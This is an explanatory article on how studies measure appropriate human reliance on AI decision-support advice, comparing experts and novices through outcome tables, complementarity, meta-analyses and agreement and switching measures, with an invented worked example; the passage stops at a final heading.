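# Measuring appropriate reliance when experts and novices use AI explanations

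## What a reliance study records, and who counts as an expert

Decision-support systems recommend an answer to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a model might suggest a diagnosis to a doctor reading a scan, or recommend that a loan officer refuse an application. Many systems add an explanation, which can be anything on the screen that justifies the AI's answer, such as highlighted words, similar past cases or a written rationale. Because models make mistakes, the person should follow the advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance.

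People often rely on AI inappropriately, and Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, name this as a main reason why people and AI together often make worse decisions than expected. Explanations are one proposed remedy. Researchers can test whether they work, and also whether they work differently for experts and novices. The second question is harder to answer than it sounds, because the two groups get different numbers of cases right even without AI.

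Definitions of appropriate reliance differ slightly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of the field's measures, use a definition from Schemmer and colleagues: the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) want people to rely on the system where it is accurate or, more precisely, where it is more accurate than humans. The first of these two wordings sets the same standard for everyone, but the second, applied to a whole task, can make the standard depend on the person's own accuracy. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a person who scores 60% should rely on it and a person who scores 90% should not.

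Reliance is also distinct from trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Its correlation with how often they used the AI's explanation was 0.26. Questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do, so reliance studies record decisions.

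### Two-stage and one-stage trials

In a two-stage trial, the person answers, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The design comes from psychological research on advice between people, for which the usual reference is *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). In that research, a judge makes the decision and an advisor only recommends. In AI studies, the software is the advisor.

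*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows what this looks like to a participant. Participants answered eight personal-finance questions, each with four or five options, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. After each answer, a message from the AI was typed out on the screen, usually a short analysis ending in a recommendation. Participants then saw the question again with their first choice filled in, and could keep it or change it. They were never told whether they or the AI had been right.

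In a one-stage trial, the participant sees the case and the advice together and answers once. This is simpler to run, but it doesn't record what the participant would have answered before seeing the advice. If the AI and the participant are both right, the participant may have known the answer or copied it, and the record is the same either way. The main criticism of earlier work in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) is that without an answer from before the advice, nobody can separate reliance from an outcome that would have happened anyway. An experimenter can estimate average unaided accuracy, say 60%, by recruiting a second group who never see the AI, but this doesn't show which questions each participant would have missed.

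The two-stage trial also has a drawback, because committing to an answer before seeing the advice may change how people treat that advice. If a workplace shows the model's output on the screen along with the case, the one-stage trial is closer to how people work there.

### Eight outcomes and three ways of scoring them

In a two-stage trial, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. The literature contains three views of reliance, each with its own names for these combinations. The table follows Casolin and colleagues' alignment of these names, with "good" and "bad" added.

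| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | bad: over-reliance | not scored | bad: detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | good: appropriate reliance | not scored | good: beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | bad: under-reliance | bad: incorrect self-reliance | bad: detrimental self-reliance |
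| wrong | right | right | good: appropriate reliance | good: correct AI reliance | good: beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | bad: over-reliance | bad: incorrect AI reliance | bad: detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | good: appropriate reliance | good: correct self-reliance | good: beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | bad: under-reliance | not scored | bad: detrimental under-reliance |
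| right | right | right | good: appropriate reliance | not scored | good: beneficial reliance |

In every row that a view scores, a right final answer is good and a wrong one is bad. The views differ over which rows count and what a wrong answer is evidence of.

The traditional view, which Casolin and colleagues attribute to Vasconcelos and colleagues, does not use the person's first answer, so it can be applied in one-stage trials. The four "appropriate" rows are the four with a right final answer, so appropriate reliance under this view is the same as accuracy, with the errors sorted by whether the AI was right. This is awkward in the top row, where the person's first answer, the AI's advice, and the final answer are all wrong. The case counts as over-reliance even though the advice may have changed nothing.

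To deal with this, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the appropriateness view in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. It scores only the four middle rows, where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right and the other was wrong, because the final answer there shows whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Two ratios summarise those rows. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right AI advice in which the final answer is right, and relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong AI advice in which the final answer stays right. On a yes/no question, the four middle rows are exactly the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. With more than two options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and the view excludes those cases.

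The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, concerns how technology influences its user, for better or worse. It has a label for each of the eight rows. Its terms can mislead anyone comparing papers, because the dominance label for switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "beneficial over-reliance", while in the traditional view over-reliance is always an error.

Some studies do not fit the table. In the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, each question had two good options, so a participant could switch from one right answer to another by following the advice. The AI also never gave wrong advice, which leaves half of the rows empty. Personal and moral advice may have no objectively correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out, and then it cannot be scored as right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe a bird identification study by Morrison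 and colleagues in which a correct prediction could come with an incorrect explanation, or an incorrect prediction with a correct explanation. Scoring the explanation as right or wrong too doubles the table from eight rows to sixteen.

### What the studies measure, and on whom

For their review, Raees and Papangelis searched Scopus in mid-2025 and the ACM Digital Library in December 2025 for work from 2018 onwards, which returned 729 results. They kept full peer-reviewed papers that tested human subjects on decisions with AI advice and measured appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance from behaviour. They excluded papers that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching. This left 22 papers, most from 2023 to 2025. Ten take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

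| Measure | Studies, of 22 | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 | share of final answers that are right |
| Over-reliance | 13 | going along with wrong advice |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | first wrong, AI right: how often the person ends up right |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | first right, AI wrong: how often the person stays right |
| Agreement fraction | 8 | share of final answers that match the AI's |
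| Under-reliance | 8 | ending up wrong despite right advice |
| Switch fraction | 7 or 8 | how often people change their answer to the AI's |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 | share of disagreement cases that end up right |

Raees and Papangelis count eight studies for the switch fraction in their text but list seven in their table. Measures with the same name are not always calculated the same way. The over-reliance formula in the review's appendix counts only answers that changed from right to wrong, whereas the traditional view also includes answers that were wrong from the start.

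Twenty of the 22 papers used trials with two or more stages and four used one-stage trials, with a few using both. These counts don't represent the whole field, because the reviewers selected papers that measured appropriate reliance. Several of those measures need a first answer, and one-stage studies that reported only accuracy were not eligible.

Of the 22 studies, 20 tested lay people or crowd workers, the paid volunteers of online task platforms. The samples were not small, averaging about 309 participants per study, but nearly all the participants were novices. Raees and Papangelis list one of the other two studies under a general population and the other, the medical work by Cabitza and colleagues, under actual users. About 45% of the studies set tasks unrelated to what their participants knew. The measures in the table above have therefore been tested mostly on people with no special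 skill at the task, and these papers offer very little help to a researcher who wants to compare experts with novices.

### Four meanings of "expert"

A researcher comparing experts with novices can sort people in at least four ways: by credential, by years of experience, by measured accuracy, or by how expert they believe themselves to be. These criteria can put the same person in different groups.

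A credential is easy to check, but it covers a whole profession, while an experiment tests one narrow task. Ruscio (2000), writing about clinical prediction, noted research showing that judges' professional backgrounds were largely unrelated to their accuracy. Years of experience are also an unreliable sign of expertise when people don't learn the right answers, because practice without correction doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that physicians often get no feedback on whether their diagnoses were right.

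Measured accuracy is the definition of expertise most directly tied to how reliance is calculated, since unaided accuracy (the share of cases a person gets right before seeing any advice) determines how many cases fall in each row of the outcome table. The experimenter has to ask a set of unaided questions, and a small set gives a poor measure, because on two questions a person can only score 0, 50 or 100%.

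The finance experiment asked participants three questions about their own financial skill and labelled the 30% who rated themselves highest as experts, 115 people out of 455. These self-perceived experts were clearly more confident than the other participants, but their accuracy differed much less. On the last two questions, they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 69 out of 100, against 47 for everyone else. Their first answers to those questions were right 71% of the time in one condition and 65% in the other, against 60% and 61% for the rest. On the four questions before those, there was no consistent gap in accuracy.

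Wolczynski and colleagues then replaced self-perception with measured accuracy and found no significant sign of the same pattern (every p-value was above 0.27). They concluded that the pattern depends on people's belief in their competence rather than on competence itself. The role of belief is well supported, but the claim about competence rests on accuracy scores from two or six questions. The estimates are also imprecise (in one version the interaction was −0.2 with a standard error of 0.95), so actual accuracy could still play a sizeable role.

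So two papers can both report on "experts" while one has studied confidence and the other skill.

### Moderation as a difference between two differences

Suppose experts follow AI advice less often than novices do. That is a difference between groups, and it has no bearing yet on explanations. The claim that an explanation helps one group more than the other, moderation by expertise, needs four numbers: the outcome for experts with and without the explanation, and the outcome for novices with and without it. Write $E$ for experts and $N$ for novices:

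$$M = (E_{\text{with}} - E_{\text{without}}) - (N_{\text{with}} - N_{\text{without}})$$

Each bracket is the effect of the explanation in one group, and $M$ is the difference between the two effects. "Without" has to mean AI advice with no explanation. If it means no AI at all, each bracket mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice.

The same subtraction works for any second factor. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied whether people saw explanations and whether the AI gave a single fused recommendation or decomposed it by type of input. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with fused advice and by 3.8 points with decomposed advice. The format of the advice therefore moderated the effect by 1.7 points, although this subtraction doesn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. Moderation by expertise is calculated the same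 way, with novices and experts in place of the two formats.

The finance experiment has all four numbers, although it varied abstention rather than explanation. One group had an AI that withheld its advice on two of the first six questions, and the other had an AI that always advised. Everyone then got advice on the last two questions, and acceptance was measured as how often people changed their answer to the AI's. Among self-perceived experts, acceptance was 38.2% with the constant advisor and 53.3% with the selective one. Among the rest, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, respectively. The effects of abstention are therefore +15.1 and −5.3 points, so $M$ is 20.4 points. The 35-point gap between the groups under the constant advisor is also large, but $M$ excludes it because it is a difference in level.

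Testing $M$ is separate from testing the effect within each group. In the regression with controls, the interaction was distinguishable from zero (p = 0.016), but the fall among non-experts was not when tested by itself. The data therefore support the claim that the two groups responded differently, but do not establish that a selective advisor puts non-experts off. The opposite mistake is probably more common, where a study finds a significant effect among novices and none among experts, then reports moderation without testing the difference between the groups. With a small expert sample, that result can occur even when the explanation has the same effect on both groups.

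The result also depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff for counting someone as an expert. Wolczynski and colleagues set theirs at 3.667 on a five-point scale and also report results for other cutoffs. At the chosen cutoff, the interaction is 1.05 in log-odds. At the two lower cutoffs it is 0.29 and 0.63, neither distinguishable from zero, and at the highest it is 2.07, based on about 30 people. They take this to mean that the effect appears only in people who regard themselves as genuinely expert, which may be right. But a team that chose a slightly lower cutoff would have reported no moderation.

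### A worked example

With invented numbers, we can see how a measure behaves when the truth is known. In this example, the AI answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Working alone, novices answer 60 correctly and experts 90. We assume that errors are independent, meaning that the questions the AI gets wrong are no harder for people than the others. The AI and novices are therefore both right on 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 questions. The other combinations of right and wrong answers, and the counts for experts, are calculated the same way.

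| Before any advice | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 72 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 32 | 8 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 2 |

Novices disagree with the AI on 44 questions and experts on 26. The AI is right in 32 of the novices' disagreements but only 8 of the experts'. A novice who always deferred to the AI in a disagreement would therefore be right about 73% of the time, compared with about 31% for an expert.

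Treating human and AI errors as independent is a simplification. Questions that are hard for a model may well be hard for people too, and this overlap changes the cell counts considerably. With novices still right on 60 questions and the AI on 80, the novices' "both wrong" cell could be anything from 0 to 20. At 20, novices are wrong on every question the AI gets wrong, so they could not correct it on any of them.

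Last, the example needs a rule for how people respond to the advice, which is the same for both groups. When a person's first answer is wrong and the AI is right, the person ends up right half the time, a relative AI reliance of 0.5. When the first answer is right and the AI is wrong, the person keeps it three times in four, a relative self-reliance of 0.75. Nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Because experts and novices respond identically to each type of disagreement, a measure can give them different scores only because one group knew more answers to begin with. In this example, the effect of an explanation would be a change in one or both of these two rates, and moderation by expertise would be a larger change in one group than in the other.

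## Accuracy gains, and the comparison with the human alone and the AI alone

The most direct measure of AI advice is how many more answers people get right with it. In a two-stage trial, this accuracy gain is the number of wrong answers people correct after seeing the advice, minus the number of right answers they change to wrong ones.

In the worked example, novices start with 60 right answers. The AI is right on 32 of the answers they get wrong, and they correct half of these, gaining 16. It is wrong on 12 of the answers they get right, and they change a quarter of these to wrong answers, losing 3. Their total therefore rises by 13, to 73. Experts start with 90 right answers. The AI is right on 8 of the answers they get wrong and wrong on 18 of those they get right. At the same rates, they gain 4 and lose 4.5 on average, so their total falls to 89.5.

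The gain is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many answers people changed. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) counted the outcomes of seven sets of two-stage clinical trials. In one set, endoscopists made about 10,600 decisions diagnosing video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. After seeing the advice, they corrected 1,072 wrong answers and changed 713 right answers to wrong ones. The net gain was 359 answers, or 3.4 percentage points, because new mistakes cancelled two thirds of the corrections. A gain near zero, like the experts' −0.5, could mean that people ignored the advice or that they changed many answers in both directions.

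### Three contrasts that papers run together

An accuracy gain has to be measured against a baseline. If adding an explanation to the AI's advice leads novices to correct 20 of their 32 correctable answers instead of 16, while they still change 3 correct answers to wrong ones, they finish with 77 correct answers.

| Contrast | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted against unaided | 77 − 60 | +17 |
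| Explanation against advice without explanation | 77 − 73 | +4 |
| Assisted against the better of human and AI alone | 77 − 80 | −3 |

All three results are based on the same 77 right answers. Comparing them only with the answers of novices working alone would attribute the whole 17-point gain to the explanation, although 13 points come from the advice. A paper that reported only the explanation's 4 points would leave out that the AI alone makes fewer mistakes.

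The right baseline depends on the decision. An organisation deciding whether to build explanations should compare advice with and without them. To decide whether to keep people in the process, it needs the accuracy of the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call an improvement on the human alone "human augmentation" and an improvement on both the human alone and the AI alone "human-AI synergy". They point out that augmentation can be the right goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

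Even comparing AI advice with and without an explanation can be misleading. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people follow the AI more often. If everyone copied the AI on every question, novices' accuracy would rise from 73 to 80 without their getting any better at spotting its mistakes, while experts' accuracy would fall from 89.5 to 80.

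### Complementarity has a different bar for each group

Complementarity, which is the same thing as synergy, means that the person with the AI is more accurate than the better of the two alone:

$$A_{\text{together}} > \max(A_{\text{human}}, A_{\text{AI}})$$

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, call this complementary team performance and note that researchers have rarely observed it. Neither group in the worked example achieves it.

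| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 | 90 |
| AI alone | 80 | 80 |
| With the AI | 73 | 89.5 |
| Difference from the human alone | +13 | −0.5 |
| Difference from the AI alone | −7 | +9.5 |
| Difference from the better of the two | −7 | −0.5 |

Novices were more accurate with the AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Experts using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone, but would have done slightly better to ignore it. Both groups therefore fell short of the more accurate of the two baselines, which was the AI alone for novices and the person alone for experts.

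Definitions of complementarity also vary. Schoeffer and colleagues define it as final decisions that are better than they would be without human involvement, so they always compare against the AI alone. The experts meet that definition, because their final decisions were 9.5 points more accurate than the AI's. Readers who see a claim that experts "complement" a model should check which definition the paper uses.

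If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, the two comparisons reduce to four counts:

$$A_{\text{together}} - A_{\text{human}} = \text{corrected} - \text{spoiled}$$

$$A_{\text{together}} - A_{\text{AI}} = \text{right answers kept} - \text{wrong answers kept}$$

The second line counts only cases in which the person overrules the AI. The person moves one ahead of the AI by keeping a right answer against wrong advice, and one behind by keeping a wrong answer against right advice. Novices keep 9 right answers and 16 wrong ones, which puts them 7 behind the AI. Experts keep 13.5 right answers and 4 wrong ones, which puts them 9.5 ahead.

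Campagner and colleagues prove that the accuracy of a person using AI only needs to be compared with that of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. If the AI is more accurate, the person has to be right more often than wrong when overruling it. If the person is more accurate, they have to gain more correct answers than they lose by switching to the AI's answer. Novices and experts therefore need different skills to improve on the better of the two.

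In four of the seven clinical studies, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, even when they had its help. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can suppress human correction. Their own counts point more to the opposite problem, that the doctors fell short of the AI mainly because they overruled it too often. In the knee MRI study, radiologists kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but also in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. In the other three studies, doctors kept about 85% of their right answers when the AI's advice was wrong, and 59% to 66% of their wrong answers when its advice was right.

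Researchers can also set the wrong bar by pooling their participants. Suppose they recruit equal numbers of novices and experts from the worked example and report only averages. Average accuracy is 75 unaided and 81.25 with the AI, above the AI's own 80. The researchers would report complementarity, even though the novices are 7 points short of their bar and the experts half a point short of theirs. Pooling includes the experts' high scores in the average but compares that average with a bar of 80, when the experts' own bar is 90.

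### Error overlap sets an upper limit

A person who only chooses between their own answer and the AI's can't be right when both are wrong. In the worked example, both are wrong on 8 questions for novices and 2 for experts, so perfect choices would give novices 92 correct answers and experts 98.

These limits depend on the assumption that errors are independent. The next table keeps the experts at 90 correct answers and the AI at 80, and varies only how many of the experts' 10 errors fall on questions that the AI also gets wrong. The last column uses the same response rates as before.

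| Experts' errors that the AI shares | Answers they could correct | Answers they could spoil | Upper limit | Score with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 (independent errors) | 8 | 18 | 98 | 89.5 |
| All 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 87.5 |

If the AI shares all of the experts' errors, their possible gain is zero. The AI gives wrong advice on every question they miss and on 10 questions they had right, so the best they can do is ignore it. An experimenter who knew only the two accuracy figures, 90 and 80, could not tell this case from one in which the experts could reach 100.

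In real tasks, the human and the AI can be wrong on many of the same cases. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists were wrong on 23% of cases and the AI on 27%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 6% of cases, but both were wrong on 13%. This overlap lowers the maximum accuracy for someone choosing between the two answers from about 94% to 87%. The endoscopists reached 80% with the AI, up from 77% alone, so they achieved complementarity.

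*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar obstacle in forecasting, where complementary gains depend on how human and model errors correlate as well as on how accurate each partner is. Current models did not naturally meet the conditions for these gains on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make a model's errors opposite to people's had limited effect.

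The limit does not apply when people rethink an answer that the AI agrees with. In a study of spinal X-rays, the doctor's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong in 14 cases, and the doctor's final answer was right in 10 of them. However, doctors also abandoned a right answer in 16 of the 177 cases where the AI had agreed with it, so this rethinking lost more right answers than it gained. Their accuracy still rose by 9 points, because by following the AI they corrected 38 answers and changed only 5 from right to wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that with more than two options, the human and the AI may also settle on an answer that neither first proposed.

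### Complementarity potential

Hemmer and colleagues distinguish the theoretical potential for complementarity from the effect that people realise. For someone choosing between two answers, we can take the potential as the upper limit minus the better partner's score. Novices then have a potential of 12 points (92 minus the AI's 80), and experts have 8 (98 minus their own 90). The realised effects are −7 points for novices and −0.5 for experts.

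Hemmer and colleagues name two reasons a human and an AI might do better together than either would alone. One is information asymmetry, where one partner has information the other lacks, as when a doctor has talked to the patient but the model has only the scan. The other is capability asymmetry, where the partners differ in what they can do with the information they have. Either asymmetry can lead the partners to make mistakes on different cases.

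This separation helps to explain why experts may gain nothing from an explanation. They may be handling the advice badly, or the advice may have no potential to correct their errors. A better explanation could fix the first problem, but it would do little about the second unless it led experts to reconsider answers that both they and the AI had got wrong. To tell these problems apart, researchers need to report how often both were wrong, which average accuracy doesn't show.

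### The 2024 meta-analysis

The most cited evidence on complementarity is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept those that reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Their search returned 5,126 papers, and the 74 that qualified described 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

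To combine results from such different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Human with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
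| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, where that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

AI advice usually helped people, but on average people working with AI did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone. The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. The AI outperformed the human in 249 of the 370 comparisons, so the negative average partly reflects which experiments researchers chose to run. Using the higher of two measured scores as the baseline also raises the baseline slightly when the scores are close, because the higher score is more likely to have been inflated by chance.

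Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at knowing when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in which the AI was 73% accurate on both fake hotel reviews and bird images. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. On the bird images, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was more than either scored alone.

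As a rough check of this idea, we can apply the worked example's response rates to the hotel reviews and assume independent errors. People with the AI should then score 68%, almost exactly what they did score. The same rates give only 82% for the birds, well below the observed 90%. The bird result suggests unusually good judgement about when to follow the AI, perhaps because some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate it was on that type of image. The shortfall on the hotel reviews needs no special explanation, because people who start far behind the AI will usually stay behind it unless they are very good at judging its advice.

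In the meta-analysis, neither explanations nor expertise made a significant difference to the effect against the better partner. The effect was −0.25 with an explanation and −0.21 without one, and it was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor separately, so these averages can't show whether explanations help novices more than experts. They suspected that some of their factors interact but had too few studies to detect it.

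### Re-analyses and updates

Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give less attention to explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same 74 studies and reached a more hopeful view. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 trials and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI or its explanations. Only 10 of the studies gave such feedback in any condition.

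When people received explanations without feedback, the effect relative to the better partner was −0.31, with a 95% credible interval from −0.48 to −0.11. With both explanations and feedback it was +0.30, but this estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. If the difference is real, the original finding that explanations made no difference came from averaging two quite different situations. Berger and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways.

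The 2024 results describe an earlier generation of AI, mostly classifiers and other predictive models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI and include almost none of the same studies. AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as new work appears. The October 2026 run includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Removing outlying experiments shrinks the second difference to −0.20.

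Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, include a score for the AI alone. The rest can show whether generative AI helps people, but not whether the combination outperforms the AI alone. The automated extraction is another reason for caution, because the authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

The update also found larger gains over unaided people where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). These gains are measured against people who had no AI, which is a different baseline from the 2024 result, so the finding does not necessarily reverse that result. The experiments also differ in many other respects. The explanations may have contributed to the larger gains, or the AIs that gave them may have given better advice. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

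### When the AI overtakes the expert

As models improve, experts using AI need higher accuracy to outperform the AI alone. Suppose the experts in the worked example still score 90 without AI, respond to advice as before, and work with a series of increasingly accurate AIs whose errors remain independent of their own.

| AI alone | Experts with the AI | Better partner alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
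| 75 | 88.1 | expert, 90 | −1.9 |
| 80 | 89.5 | expert, 90 | −0.5 |
| 85 | 90.9 | expert, 90 | +0.9 |
| 90 | 92.3 | equal, 90 | +2.3 |
| 95 | 93.6 | AI, 95 | −1.4 |

The experts' score with the AI rises in every row, but the verdict on complementarity changes twice. When the AI's accuracy is 90% or lower, the experts need to score higher with the AI than they do alone. Above 90%, they need to beat the AI alone, whose score rises faster than theirs. A team that repeated its experiment with a model at 95% accuracy instead of 90% would report that complementarity had disappeared, even though its experts were making fewer mistakes.

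With these response rates, experts achieve complementarity only if the AI's accuracy is between about 82% and 93%, and novices only if it is between about 43% and 69%. An AI that is right 80% of the time is therefore slightly too weak for the experts and too strong for the novices. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a more general version of this range. Complementarity is possible only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help the person before it is good enough to replace them. More overlap between the partners narrows the range, and if one partner is wrong only on cases the other also gets wrong, a person choosing between their answers can never beat the better partner.

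The fixed response rates are the weakest part of this calculation, because people adjust to the quality of the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues cite Dunning and colleagues (2024), who found that people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. Experts working with a 95% accurate AI might overrule it less often than the table assumes. Their accuracy would then be closer to 95%, but to exceed that they would still have to be right in more than half of the cases where they overruled the AI.

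## Agreement, switching and over-reliance rates

Accuracy shows how well people do with an AI, while several other common measures count how often they take its advice. In the worked example, experts and novices score differently on these measures even though both groups respond to advice identically.

### Agreement and switching

The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction counts only the answers that people changed to match the AI's. Some researchers divide these switches by all trials, and others divide them by only the trials where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's.

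Novices in the worked example agree with the AI on 56 questions before they see its advice (48 where both are right and 8 where both are wrong). They switch on 19 of their 44 disagreements, 16 times to a right answer and 3 times to a wrong one. Experts initially agree with the AI on 74 questions and switch on 8.5 of their 26 disagreements.

| Measure | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 75 of 100 = 75% | 82.5 of 100 = 82.5% |
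| Switch fraction, all trials | 19 of 100 = 19% | 8.5 of 100 = 8.5% |
| Switch fraction, disagreement cases | 19 of 44 = 43% | 8.5 of 26 = 33% |

Experts agree with the AI more often than novices do, but they follow it less by either switch fraction. They agree more because they, like the AI, know more of the answers, so their answers match the AI's more often even without its influence.

The gap in switching on disagreement has a different cause. Both groups accept the AI's advice more readily when it is right, and it is right in most of the cases where novices disagree with it but in less than a third of those where experts do. Experts therefore switch less often on average.

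The choice between the two measures can also determine whether an experiment has a positive result. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Their second experiment compared three ways of presenting the AI's prediction: alone, with a confidence score, or with a bar chart explaining how much each attribute contributed. Presentation significantly affected switching in disagreement cases (p = 0.028) but not agreement (p = 0.537), although both measures came from the same decisions by 27 people. Confidence scores produced the effect on switching. People who saw the explanation switched about as often as those who saw the prediction alone (p = 0.66).

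Agreement is less sensitive than switching because it includes the cases that matched from the start. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants were right 63% of the time and the AI 75%. If their errors were independent, their answers would match on about 56% of trials before any advice. A 10-point rise in switching would then raise agreement by only about 4 points, which chance differences in initial agreement could easily hide. Zhang and colleagues call switching the stricter measure because it requires an intentional act.

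The first experiment used two denominators for the switch percentage. In some conditions, participants had to decide whether to hand the question to the AI without seeing its prediction, and the switch percentage was the share of all trials they handed over. In the other conditions, it was the share of disagreement cases in which they switched. The finding that showing the prediction made no difference to switching (p = 0.643) is therefore based on comparing percentages with different denominators.

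Another way to handle matching answers is to show no advice for them. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes a yes/no experiment in which the AI's advice appeared only when it contradicted the participant. In a pre-study with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the AI agreed with, which is also the worked example's assumption. The drawback is that participants learn that any advice means the AI disagrees with them, and they never see it confirm a right answer.

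### Accuracy on initial disagreement

The switch fraction does not distinguish switches that correct an answer from switches that make it wrong. Accuracy on initial disagreement is the share of disagreement cases in which the final answer is right. In the worked example, novices' final answers are right in 25 of their 44 disagreements (16 corrected answers and 9 right answers kept), or 57%. Experts' final answers are right in 17.5 of 26, or 67%.

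Both groups could have scored higher by following a fixed rule. Experts could have scored 69% by never switching, 2 points above their actual score, and novices could have scored 73% by always switching, 16 points above theirs. The experts' higher score therefore doesn't mean that they handle disagreements better.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, reported all three measures for the same people. In two-stage trials, 249 online participants answered logical reasoning questions with four options each, with help from an AI that was right on four questions out of six. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help. The researchers then grouped them by whether that estimate was too low, accurate or too high.

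| | Estimate too low | Accurate | Estimate too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Switch fraction, disagreement cases | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Accuracy on initial disagreement | 65% | 53% | 28% |

Participants who underestimated themselves and those who judged themselves accurately agreed with the AI and switched answers at nearly the same rates, but they differed by 12 points in how often they ended up right after a disagreement. Agreement and switching rates alone would have suggested that the two groups used the AI in the same way. Half of the participants saw highlighted phrases as an explanation, but these made no significant difference to any of the measures.

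He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on the AI. The figures fit that, but the grouping exaggerates the accuracy gaps, because someone who does unusually well on six questions is more likely to have underestimated their score, and someone who does badly to have overestimated it. After a tutorial about their mistakes, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among participants who had underestimated their score. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial gave these people an illusion of superiority over the AI, but scores that were high partly by luck would also have fallen without a tutorial.

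### Weight of advice for numerical answers

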